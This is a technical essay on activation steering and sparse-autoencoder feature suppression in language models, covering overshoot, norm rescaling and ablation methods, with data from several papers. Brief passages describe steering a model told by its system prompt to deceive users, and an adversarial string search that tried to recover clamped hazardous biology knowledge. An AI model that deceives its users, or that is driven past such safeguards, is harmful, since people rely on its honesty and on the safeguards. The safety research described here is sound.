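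The detector is also biased toward the failures that joint suppression produces. The codes it searches for, including "(CCL)" and "Vc.", appear in the joint outputs, so the researchers presumably wrote it after seeing how joint suppression fails. Suppressing another direction might cause a different characteristic failure, which this detector would miss. The detector may also miss some joint failures, since an earlier draft of the paper reports the placeholder pattern in 10 of the 12 joint recipes and the strict detector flags only 4. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have released all the generated text, so other researchers can recount the failures.

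The Qwen results, in the lower half of the table, are different. All three interventions did heavy damage, and by the general measures they did similar amounts. Random directions removed about a third of the normal lexical diversity and triggered the loop rules twice as often as the feature directions did. Diversity was lowest under joint suppression, even though invented codes can inflate the score, but suppressing the philosophy feature alone left the smallest share of answers intact, 1 of 90. Joint suppression on Qwen therefore did a distinctive kind of damage, but not clearly more damage overall than an equally long push in an arbitrary direction.

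(How strict a baseline a random direction provides is a separate matter. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering experiments, notes that uniformly random directions preserve nothing about the original except its scale.)

### What the loop rules missed

Among the runs described so far, the joint set at +500 is the clearest case of damage that the loop and length rules did not detect. None of its 36 control answers triggered a rule, yet their diversity was 0.35 of normal and none was lexically intact. In the same run, 32 of 36 answers gained philosophical vocabulary, so without the diversity score the run would have looked as if one topic had transferred into another without damaging the text.

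A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found a more extreme example. Amplifying one of them at +500 produced strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings, ...". The rules flagged nothing, although the type-token ratio was 0.09, compared with 0.62 without steering. The problem was not evident from likelihood either, which was only 1.3 times the baseline.

Diversity can fail to reflect damage that the loop rules detect. When the researchers doubled joint suppression from −500 to −1,000, the share of answers flagged by the loop rules rose from 4.2% to 30.6%. But diversity rose back from 0.56 to 0.95 and negative log-likelihood fell from 1.41 to 1.04, both of which suggest less damage. A study that used only one of these two measures could have reported that coherence recovers as suppression gets stronger.

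The audit also shows that steering does not always cause this damage. With the self-disclaimer feature at −500, on prompts about the model itself, Qwen's diversity was 0.94 of normal, about twice its level at +500. On Gemma and Llama, some settings changed how the model spoke without changing its diversity.

### Five unrelated triples

To test whether subtracting any three SAE features together would remove a recipe's content, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked other triples by rules they fixed before the run. A feature qualified if it was active in the practical answers, with an average strength of at least 1, and did not help distinguish philosophical answers from the rest. From the 71 features that qualified, they drew five triples that shared no features, keeping every pairwise cosine within ±0.25 and the length of each triple's sum within 0.03 of the original's. They then subtracted each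 triple at −500 on the same six prompts.

| Triple | Placeholder text | Flagged by loop and length rules | Lexical diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (philosophy, disclaimer, wonder) | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Unrelated A | 0 of 72 | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| Unrelated B | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| Unrelated C | 0 of 72 | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| Unrelated D | 0 of 72 | 54.2% | 1.17 |
| Unrelated E | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.39 |

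None of the 360 answers from the unrelated triples was a placeholder, so the pattern seems to be specific to the original triple. But those answers come from only five directions, which makes them weaker statistical evidence than 360 independent results would be. If exactly one of the six directions tested produced placeholders for reasons unrelated to philosophy, there would still be a one-in-six chance that it was the original triple's.

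In every other respect, the unrelated triples did about as much harm or more. All five had a higher rate of loops and truncated answers than the original, and two had much lower diversity. More than half of triple D's answers failed the loop and length rules, but its diversity was above normal, which would be consistent with many answers breaking off early.

The selection rule required these features to be active in practical answers, so they are relevant to the control tasks. Damage from suppressing them is therefore less surprising than damage from suppressing a philosophy feature. They are a good control for testing whether the placeholder pattern is special, but they provide little evidence about whether suppressing irrelevant features is generally harmful.

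The table also contains the best evidence on Qwen that the direction of the subtraction matters. Suppressing each of the six triples moved the activation by nearly the same distance, but the loop and length rules flagged between 4% and 54% of the answers, depending on the triple. Differences that large among groups of 72 answers are very unlikely to be noise. However, this comparison matches only the length of the subtraction, so the resulting activations may still differ in norm and angle.

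### Llama and Gemma

The case for direction has evidence beyond the placeholder pattern, which comes from one small model and a detector fitted to it. The other two models fail in different ways, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared conditions in those models using general measures of damage.

The result is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suppressing the three features together reduced lexical diversity to 0.30 of normal, and suppressing a single feature at matched size reduced it to 0.27, while random directions of the same size left it at 0.90. Llama is also the only one of the three models whose SAE was made for the chat model itself, so its feature directions didn't come from a different model. The size of the push evidently matters as well as its direction, because the same single feature kept 0.86 of normal diversity at a coefficient of −10, the strongest suppression in the basic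 sweep.

For Gemma-2-2B-it, the researchers chose three features associated with disclaimers and comparisons between AI and humans. These features are much closer to orthogonal than the Qwen set, with all pairwise cosines within 0.015 of zero. Steering all three together, each at ±200, moves the activation by about 345 units, so the matched control used five random directions at ±345. The table gives the share of control answers that failed the loop and length rules.

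| Condition on Gemma | Distance moved | Flagged control answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint suppression, −200 | 345 | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| Random, −345 | 345 | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| Joint amplification, +200 | 345 | 21 of 36 (58.3%) |
| Random, +345 | 345 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| One feature amplified, +200 | 200 | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| One feature amplified, +400 | 400 | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |

Under suppression, there is no gap between the three features together and the random directions. Stronger joint suppression, at −400, broke 44.4% of the control answers, while suppressing one feature at −400 broke none by the same rules. But the joint push at −400 was about 690 units long, and the researchers didn't test a single feature or a random direction at that length. It is therefore unknown whether direction matters for suppression on Gemma.

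The gap is very large under amplification, but it is less related to the puzzle of irrelevant features because the amplified features push their own subject matter into the text. One recipe was titled "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". Unsurprisingly, a strong push towards talk of humans and AI spoils a recipe more than a random push does. Suppression doesn't force in any obvious content, so the Qwen and Llama results are harder to explain.

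*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) provides further evidence that direction matters. It uses a matrix of second derivatives to identify "sharp" directions, those of highest curvature. Steering along them produced incoherent output in 70–100% of cases. These directions overlapped with the directions of greatest natural variation no more than two random subspaces would, so a direction can be harmful without being prominent in ordinary activations.

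Together, these results are good evidence that the size of a change does not by itself determine the damage. The Llama results support this for suppression and the Gemma results for amplification. On Qwen, the spread among the triples supports it better than the main comparison does.

### Whether the three features are jointly necessary

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also draw a stronger conclusion, that the three Qwen features are "individually substitutable but jointly necessary for grounded composition". They use "grounded composition" to mean filling a fluent structure, such as a recipe, with sensible content. On their account, any one of the features can cover for the others, so the model loses this ability only when all three are suppressed.

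If so, suppressing one feature should do little harm even when the push is long, because the other two remain available. The results mostly go against this. Suppressing any one of the features at −1,000 broke the engine explanation. On Qwen, suppressing the philosophy feature alone reduced diversity to 0.65, close to the 0.56 for all three together. On Llama, suppressing the single feature did as much damage as suppressing all three. On Gemma, amplifying one feature at +400 broke 38.9% of the control answers, while amplifying all three with a slightly shorter push broke 58.3%. Combining features may therefore have an extra effect, but with 36 answers in each group, the confidence intervals overlap.

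The remaining result is the placeholder text on Qwen, with seven flagged answers for the joint set and one for the single feature. That difference is probably real. It could mean that the features compensate for one another, or simply that the combined direction $u$ happens to lead to a region where this model writes codes. Reversing the sign of one feature could distinguish these explanations. The test would suppress two features and amplify the third, with the coefficient adjusted to keep the total shift the same length. If the features can compensate for one another, the recipe should keep its content. If it still fills with codes, the effect doesn't depend on suppressing all three features together.

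A joint effect that exceeds the individual effects also doesn't show that features share a special role, because steering effects often fail to add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a test of 1,024 combinations of 16 steering features in Llama-3.1 8B, scored on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Predictions that included interactions between pairs of features ranked the combinations much better than predictions without them, scoring 0.78 against 0.59 on the paper's measure of rank fidelity. The features came from a published steering method, and the researchers did not choose them for covering the same content.

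Showing that a model needs a feature also requires a different operation, which is to remove that feature and leave everything else as it was. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine selected features that were in use during one task, at the last position of the prompt, reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar frequency and strength of activation left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 such sets.

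Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a fixed amount of each feature, so their experiment did not test the effect of removing exactly the amount present. Exact removal would probably have changed the soup recipe's activations very little, because they chose the three features for being much less active in practical answers than in philosophical ones.

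## Subtracting more of a feature than was there

Fixed subtraction can be split into exact removal and a remainder. If a feature has strength $a$ at some token and the researcher subtracts $c$, the result can be written as

$$h-c\,d=(h-a\,d)-(c-a)\,d$$

The first bracket removes the feature exactly. The second term is the overshoot, a new vector pointing opposite to the feature. When the feature is inactive, $a=0$, so there is nothing to remove and the whole subtraction is overshoot.

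On the overshoot hypothesis, this extra vector damages the text, and the recipe loses nothing that it needed.

### How large the Qwen doses were

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients of −500 and −1,000. The philosophy feature's mean strength differed by 11.87 between philosophical and practical answers, so the coefficients were about 42 and 84 times the size of that difference. They would be about 16 and 32 times too large even for the feature with the largest such difference in the SAE, which was 31.55.

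These ratios probably exaggerate the overshoot, because the researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens of an answer, and most SAE features are inactive at most tokens. A feature with a mean of 12 that fires at one token in ten averages 120 when it fires. To average 500 when active, it would have to fire at only 2.4% of tokens, or about six tokens in an answer of 256. Subtracting 500 would then roughly match the feature's strength at those six tokens and overshoot by the full 500 at the other 250. In a soup recipe, the feature may not fire at all, and the subtraction would then overshoot by 500 at every token.

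The added vectors are also large compared with the whole activation. The average activation length that guided the choice of coefficients, 1,577, was measured on prompt tokens. Activations at generated tokens are shorter, about 840 on average, so a coefficient of −500 adds a vector about 60% as long as a typical activation, and −1,000 adds one that is longer than the activation itself. A few outliers may have inflated the prompt average. *Qwen-Scope* reports that Qwen3-1.7B sometimes produces extremely long activations, especially at the first token of a text, and that the Qwen team excluded these when training the SAEs.

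### What the SAE reports and what later layers receive

Running the same SAE on the suppressed activation would not reveal that too much of the feature had been subtracted. Before its ReLU, the encoder computes $w\cdot h+b$ for each feature, where $w$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $b$ its bias. Subtracting $c\,d$ lowers that sum by $c\,(w\cdot d)$. Since $w$ and $d$ usually point in similar directions, a large subtraction makes the sum negative and the ReLU outputs zero, as it would after exact removal.

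Later layers have no such filter on what they receive. If a neuron's input weights have length one and a cosine of 0.3 with $d$, subtracting 500 units along $d$ lowers its input by 150, ignoring normalisation. If the cosine is −0.3, the same subtraction raises the input by 150, which could activate the neuron in a text where it would normally be inactive.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) encountered this blind spot in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* when they used an SAE to try to explain a steering vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to be corrected, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They had computed the vector by subtracting average activations on prompts without the trait from those on prompts with it. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the trait, so the vector should have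 negative components along many of them. The SAE gave such features a strength of exactly zero, which made them look irrelevant.

Pushing activations away from one feature can even make an SAE show another as active. One feature in the study was active on the prompts without the trait and had a cosine of −0.82 with a second feature, which was rarely active on prompts with or without the trait. The steering vector pointed away from the first feature, and the SAE showed the second as active. By the same arithmetic, subtracting 500 units of the first would add 410 units along the direction of the second. An SAE reading taken after a large subtraction can therefore miss the negative component and show a feature that the text itself did not activate.

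### Deleting information and inserting a false value

Researchers who study which parts of a model matter have a similar problem. To find out what an attention head contributes, they replace its output with an uninformative value and measure how much the predictions worsen. But the replacement value can itself make the predictions worse.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or may contradict the rest of the activations and so put the model in a state that never occurred in training. They suggest that later activations could then become incoherent, which is close to the hypothesis about the soup recipe.

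To measure how much of the damage is spoofing, they look for the least harmful replacement. Let $M(X)$ be the model's normal prediction on input $X$, and $M_v(X)$ its prediction when the component's output is fixed at $v$. The damage from $v$ is the average difference between the two,

$$\Delta(v)=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_v(X),\,M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two predictions are. Optimal ablation uses the constant $v^*$ that makes $\Delta$ smallest, which the researchers approximate by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it step by step.

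No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than $v^*$. If the replacement is random, its damage is an average of $\Delta(v)$ over the possible values, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $\Delta(v^*)$. The constant $v^*$ also contains no information about the current input, so using it removes as much of that information as any other method. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

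Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time.

| Method | Replacement value | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
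| Zero ablation | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over the task | 33.0% |
| Resample ablation | The component's value on another random input | 17.7% |
| Optimal ablation | The least harmful constant | 100% |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the damage under zero ablation and 67% under mean ablation. The true shares may be higher, because even the optimal constant can cause a little spoofing.

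Resampling inserts only values that the component produces naturally, yet about 82% of the damage was still spoofing. A value can be ordinary by itself and still clash with the rest of the activation, so keeping a feature within its natural range does not guarantee that the whole activation avoids being off-distribution.

These figures come from whole components on one kind of sentence, and zero is an arbitrary output for an attention head. For a sparse feature, zero is the most common strength. Removing the feature exactly therefore sets it to a value that is ordinary in most contexts, which may partly explain why removal tends to have so little effect.

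Fixed subtraction deletes no information. Anyone who knows $c$ and $d$ can recover the original activation by adding $c\,d$ back, and the subtraction leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged. All of its immediate effect is therefore spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense. Later layers may then lose information, for example when a neuron that should have been active outputs zero.

### The constant in the average activation

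Projection sounds safer than fixed subtraction, because it sets the component along $d$ to zero and can't push it past zero. But zero may itself be far from normal. Let $\mu$ be the average activation over ordinary text, and write each activation as $h=\mu+x$, where $x$ is the part that varies with the input and averages to zero. Projection then gives

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d=h-(\mu\cdot d)\,d-(x\cdot d)\,d$$

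The last term is the variation along $d$, which the researcher wants to remove. The term before it, $(\mu\cdot d)\,d$, is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the current text. Unless $d$ is orthogonal to $\mu$, this term is nonzero, and projection also removes a constant that was present at every token throughout training.

Later layers adapt to such constants. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)$, and training has set $b$ to offset the usual value of $w\cdot\mu$. After projection the average input to the neuron is

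$$w\cdot\mu+b-(\mu\cdot d)(w\cdot d)$$

which is the same as changing the neuron's bias by $-(\mu\cdot d)(w\cdot d)$ on every input. For example, let the component along $d$ average −80 and vary by about 10 either way. Projection raises it by 80 on average, and only about an eighth of that concerns the text at hand.

Mayne and colleagues found a constant like this that an SAE depends on. Gemma's activations on random prompts had a large negative component along one feature's direction regardless of the text, and the SAE's encoder had learned a large positive bias to cancel it. When the researchers fed the encoder a vector of zeros, which contains no features, it gave that feature a strength of 89. The encoder is not part of the language model, so this doesn't prove that the model's own layers depend on the constant in the same way, but we would expect training to adjust their biases for the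 same reason.

A small change to the formula avoids the problem. In a different part of their paper, Li and Janson subtract the mean, project, and add the mean back:

$$h'=\mu+(h-\mu)-\big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d=h-(x\cdot d)\,d$$

This removes the variation along $d$ and keeps the average. Fixed subtraction instead shifts the average activation from $\mu$ to $\mu-c\,d$ and preserves all the variation. Subtracting 500 units at every token acts like changing a later neuron's bias by $-500\,(w\cdot d)$.

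### How the damage grows with the dose

If overshoot causes the damage, small overshoots should do much less harm than large ones. The biology feature that Farrell and colleagues clamped in the original Gemma 2B fits this pattern. On the example question described earlier, clamping it to −5 had no more effect than setting it to zero, and the correct answer began to lose probability only between −10 and −15. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at clamps down to −30, an overshoot of nearly three times the feature's natural maximum.

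There are two reasons to be cautious about that tolerance. The clamp applied only at tokens where the feature was active, so it probably did not act on most tokens in unrelated questions. The unrelated test also consisted of 97 questions that the model had answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, so a slight loss of competence might not have changed its answers. A more sensitive measure, the extra prediction error on 50,000 tokens of web text, stayed very small until the clamp reached about −20. It then rose by several orders of magnitude with stronger clamps, although it remained low in absolute terms.

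Farrell and colleagues also applied the same clamping to randomly chosen features that were active on the question. Clamping some of these had no effect on the answer, while clamping others changed it but caused large side effects. Only clamping the biology features removed the knowledge without much other harm.

A control experiment tested whether any large push would have the same effect, by clamping a random feature whenever one of the biology features was active. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the biology knowledge than clamping the biology features did, and added more prediction error on web text. In the original Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well as the biology features, so the apparent forgetting in that model could have been general disruption. It is unclear why the two models differ.

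Data released by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen allow a similar comparison for fixed subtraction. Each row below shows one feature suppressed at two strengths. The column after each coefficient gives that coefficient as a fraction of the average activation length in that model's prompts.

| Model and prompts | Coefficient | Fraction of length | Lexical diversity ratio | Flagged by loop and length rules |
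|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, questions about itself | −500 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Qwen, questions about itself | −1,000 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 10.4% |
| Gemma, introspective prompts | −200 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Gemma, introspective prompts | −400 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 13.9% |
| Llama, control tasks | −10 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Llama, control tasks | −17.9 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 12.5% |

In all three models, roughly doubling the subtraction turned text with near-normal or moderately reduced diversity into heavily repetitive text. The change happened when the subtraction was between about 0.3 and 0.6 of the activation's length in each model, even though the raw coefficients differ by a factor of 50. Three features are too few to establish a general threshold, and only the Llama rows use tasks unrelated to the feature.

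The table also counts against a simple version of the overshoot hypothesis, on which any activation far outside a feature's natural range breaks the text. Subtracting 500 units of the philosophy feature overshot by about 40 times its mean difference, yet did not harm performance on the control tasks. The size of the subtracted vector relative to the whole activation seems to predict damage better than its size relative to the feature. Later layers may tolerate a surprising amount of off-distribution input along one direction, or the harm may come mainly from changes to the activation's length and angle, which also grow with the amount subtracted.

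### Limiting where the subtraction applies

A better test is to limit the amount subtracted and see whether coherence returns. If it does, and the intervention still has its intended effect, then overshoot caused at least some of the damage. Checking for the intended effect is necessary because an intervention that does nothing also leaves the text coherent.

Some proposed remedies limit where the subtraction is applied but don't change its size. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried, like Farrell and colleagues, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a Gemma model. In one method, they clamped five biology features to −300 whenever a feature's strength exceeded a small threshold, which kept common, very weak activations from triggering the clamp needlessly. In the other, activity in any of ten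 biology features triggered a clamp of −500 on a separate feature associated with refusing requests.

| Condition | Hazardous biology accuracy | Unrelated MMLU accuracy | MMLU performance retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.6% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Biology features at −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% | 93% |
| Refusal feature at −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% | 88% |

Guessing would score 25%, so both methods removed nearly all the measured biology knowledge. Both also did some harm elsewhere. The refusal feature was probably often inactive when the clamp applied. In those cases, the clamp removed nothing and only added a vector of 500 units in the opposite direction.

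Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, decided whether to clamp features once for the whole input instead of separately at each token. They picked about 20 features associated with hazardous text and calculated the share of an input's tokens at which at least one of them was active. If that share exceeded a threshold, they clamped all the selected features to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where the features were inactive. Otherwise they clamped nothing. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages exceeded it.

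With this method, Gemma 2 2B still correctly answered 29.6% of the hazardous biology questions it had previously got right, and 99.3% of the unrelated ones. With Farrell and colleagues' method, which the researchers ran for comparison, the figures were 59.2% and 99.0%. The researchers also tested the same features with and without the decision about the whole input. Clamps stronger than −100 reduced the unrelated score when the decision was left out, but when it was included the score stayed above 99% across clamps from −10 to −500.

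This shows that the damage to unrelated questions came from applying the clamp to them, often because a biology feature fired briefly in a harmless context. It doesn't show that a clamp of −500 is harmless. Most unrelated questions never received the clamp, so their scores could hardly change, and the hazardous questions still received it at full strength on every token. A model that had lost the hazardous knowledge would score near chance on those questions, but so would a model that could no longer produce sensible answers.

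Some evidence suggests that conditional clamping limits incoherence to the inputs that trigger the clamp but does not prevent it on those inputs. Khoriaty and colleagues tried to recover the biology knowledge by searching for a string of text that would make the model answer a hazardous question when added to it. The unmodified model produced text about bacteria and viral RNA, while the model with the clamped refusal feature kept producing gibberish. They tried only a small attack and did not report how often this happened.

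### Steering each token only as far as a target

Remedies that limit the size of the change are more informative. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three ways of making a model honest after a system prompt has told it to deceive the user. The researchers first found a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, and a boundary value between the two groups. Pushing towards honesty along this direction is the same operation as suppressing dishonesty, but here the suppressed trait is present, whereas in the soup recipe it was absent.

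Fixed steering adds the same vector at every token. Target steering changes only the tokens whose component $\rho$ along the unit direction is below the boundary $m$. It adds $s-\rho$ along that direction, which moves each token to $s$, a value typical of honest answers. Mirror steering changes the same tokens but reflects each across the boundary. At its basic strength it adds $2(m-\rho)$, so a token just below the boundary barely moves.

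Suppose dishonest answers average 2 along the direction and honest ones 10, with the boundary at 6. The basic fixed vector then adds 8.

| Token's starting value | After fixed steering | After target steering | After mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical dishonest) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5.5 (just below the boundary) | 13.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 10 (typical honest) | 18 | 10 | 10 |

All three methods have the same effect on a typical dishonest token. They differ on tokens that needed little or no correction, where fixed steering overshoots the most.

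On single answers from Llama-3.3-70B, fixed, target and mirror steering all restored much of the honesty, scoring about 62 to 77 out of 100, with similar coherence scores of 87 to 89. In five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about compassion, fixed steering produced the most repetition and mirror steering the least. In the compassion conversations, coherence declined under fixed steering but held steady under the other two. Fixed steering also reduced scores on three general benchmarks at the settings the researchers had chosen as best, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths.

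The limited methods kept the intended effect and lost less coherence, which is good evidence that overshoot does harm. One failure of target steering also supports this. When the researchers used it to steer Llama towards honesty, the model's scores on general benchmarks fell, while mirror steering preserved them better. Their explanation is that tokens in neutral text lay near or below the honesty boundary in this model, so target steering moved many tokens that had nothing to do with lying all the way to the target. Mirror steering moved the tokens near the boundary only slightly. On Qwen3.6-27B, target steering towards honesty did not reduce the scores.

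The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers chose the layer, strength and token positions separately for each method. Some of the differences may come from those choices. They also tested two large models using a direction built from contrasting answers, whereas the soup recipe involved SAE features in a small model.

### What overshoot leaves unexplained

Mirror steering reduced repetition in the honesty conversations to about the level of the honest baseline, so limiting the dose removed most of the visible damage there. Conditional clamping left a loss of 7–12% on unrelated questions. There is no comparable result for the three Qwen features, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not try doses near the features' natural strengths. An experiment could first remove the three features exactly, then clamp them to gradually lower values, such as −10, −30 and −100, while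 the model writes the recipe. Placeholder text at exact removal would rule out overshoot as its cause. If it appeared only at the lowest values, overshoot would be the likely explanation, though the change in length would also be larger at those values.

Even for large doses, how far an activation lies outside the natural range cannot fully explain the damage. This distance is often measured in standard deviations. If ordinary activations have standard deviation $\sigma_d$ along the direction $d$, subtracting $c$ units moves the activation by $c/\sigma_d$ standard deviations. Researchers pick features whose strength varies a lot between texts, so $\sigma_d$ is probably larger for a feature direction than for a random one, which would make a random push of the same length more abnormal. Yet on Llama, pushing along a feature's direction did far more damage than random pushes of the same length,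 presumably because later layers use what lies along a feature's direction and make little use of what lies along a random one.

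## How a change in one direction alters the norm and rescales the rest

A large subtraction also changes the length, or norm, of the activation, whatever the direction represents. Later layers receive the activation only after normalisation, so extra length along one direction shrinks the components they receive along all the others. This could explain why subtracting a feature the model doesn't use when writing a recipe can still damage the recipe.

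### The arithmetic of rescaling

Apart from its learned gains, normalisation keeps a vector's direction and sets its length to a fixed value. Suppose the feature is absent, so that its unit direction $d$ is orthogonal to $h$. By Pythagoras' theorem, subtracting $c$ units gives a vector of length

$$\lVert h-c\,d\rVert=\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+c^2}$$

Now take a second feature whose direction is orthogonal to $d$. The subtraction leaves its component in the residual stream unchanged, but normalisation then multiplies that component by

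$$s=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+c^2}}$$

instead of 1. The factor is the same for every direction orthogonal to $d$. The other features therefore keep their proportions to one another while all of them fade relative to the suppressed direction.

The factor $s$ is also the cosine between the old and new activations, and $1/s$ is the norm ratio. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured both on Qwen, so the predictions below can be checked against their results. The predictions assume an activation norm of 840 (the average at generated tokens) and a feature that is entirely absent.

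| Suppression on Qwen | Units subtracted | Norm ratio, predicted | Norm ratio, measured | Cosine, predicted | Cosine, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature, −500 | 500 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Philosophy feature, −1,000 | 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Philosophy feature, −1,500 | 1,500 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Three features, −500 | 955 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
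| Three features, −1,000 | 1,910 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Three features, −1,500 | 2,865 | 3.55 | 3.56 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The fit is close enough to conclude that these subtractions were almost entirely overshoot. Adding 1,000 units of each of the three features produced a norm ratio of 2.56, slightly more than the 2.48 from subtracting them. That gap corresponds to an average component of only about 35 units along the combined direction, which is roughly how much there was to remove.

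With the philosophy feature at −1,000, the next layer receives the original content at 64% of its usual strength, plus a component along the philosophy direction equal to −0.77 times the vector's length. The suppressed feature therefore accounts for 59% (0.77²) of the input's squared length.

A drop to 64% can have a larger effect later in the network. Feed-forward blocks in Llama-style models multiply two values computed from the same input, so where both scale in proportion to the input, the output falls to $0.64^2$, or 41%. At the end of the network, the model uses the normalised vector to compute a score for each possible token, and the difference between two tokens' scores determines their relative odds. A lead of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1. If nothing else changed, rescaling by 0.64 would cut the lead to 3.2 and the odds to about 25 to 1, so the model would produce unlikely tokens more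 often.

### When removal amplifies the rest

If the feature is present with component $a$ along $d$, the new length satisfies

$$\lVert h-c\,d\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-2ac+c^2$$

The vector gets shorter as long as $c$ is between 0 and $2a$, and it is shortest at $c=a$, when the component is gone. There the features orthogonal to $d$ grow by a factor of

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2-a^2}}$$

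For an activation of length 840, removing a component of 12 amplifies the rest by 0.01%. Removing 120 amplifies it by 1%, and removing 500 by 24%. Removing an ordinary sparse feature exactly therefore hardly rescales the rest, which fits how little it usually changes the text. The rescaling matters only for the few features that account for a large share of the activation's length.

### What the extra length does further up

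Each block adds its output to the stream it read from. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, simplified to one token,

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

where $F_i$ is an attention or feed-forward block. Doubling $h_i$ without turning it leaves the input to a feed-forward block unchanged, and so its output too, but that output now counts for half as much in the sum. If a block adds a vector of length 200, its output is 24% as long as a stream of length 840 and only 15% as long as one stretched to 1,306. Lengthening the activation thus weakens the influence of later layers, and shortening it strengthens their influence. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives a related effect in video generators, where enlarging one dominant entry of a token's activation weakens what the layers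 then add for that token.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse what happens as the steering strength grows without limit. Normalisation keeps the inputs to later blocks at a fixed length, so the total those blocks can add stays bounded however large the coefficient becomes. The subtracted vector eventually outweighs everything else, and the final normalised activation points along $-d$ whatever the prompt was. The model would then give the same next-token probabilities at every position. Qwen had moved well towards this limit when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three features at −1,500. The cosine with the original activation was 0.27, and 51.4% of the answers failed the loop and length rules.

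The residual stream's norm also grows naturally with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports an average norm of 9.26 at the start of Llama-3.2-1B and 941.86 at the end. Subtracting 10 units would greatly change an activation near the start but barely affect one near the end, so coefficients from different layers aren't comparable.

If blocks respond mainly to direction, turning an activation should do more harm than stretching it by the same distance. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) tested this on Pythia-410M, a small open model whose activations are typically 15 to 25 units long. For a displacement of one unit, turning the activation raised prediction error 42.9 times as much as changing its length. For displacements of ten units or more, the ratio was only 1.69, probably because both kinds of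 change had already disrupted the model about as much as possible. On a test of grammatical judgement, however, changing the length did more harm, so length matters too. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found that scrambling the direction of one large part of the activation disrupted the output far more than shrinking that part.

Subtracting an absent feature rotates the activation and increases its norm. Both changes depend on $s$, so separating their effects requires an intervention that sets direction and norm independently.

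### Setting angle and length separately

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, did this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets to steer towards truthfulness, non-toxicity and positive sentiment, intervening at 75% of each model's depth. They did not test suppression.

They computed each direction from the average difference between 256 pairs of contrasting answers. They also confirmed that the concepts lie in the activation's direction, not its length. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple classifier was right 92.5% of the time given the full activation, 92.4% given the activation scaled to length one, and 53.4% given only the length.

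The central comparison fixes the angle for each token. Let $\gamma$ be the target cosine between the steered activation and the concept direction. One method adds just enough of the direction to reach $\gamma$ and lets the vector grow. The other, spherical steering, rotates the activation to the same $\gamma$ and keeps its original length. Both produce exactly the same direction. If the activation starts out orthogonal to the concept, addition makes it longer by a factor of

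$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

which is 1.05 at $\gamma=0.3$ and 1.40 at $\gamma=0.7$.

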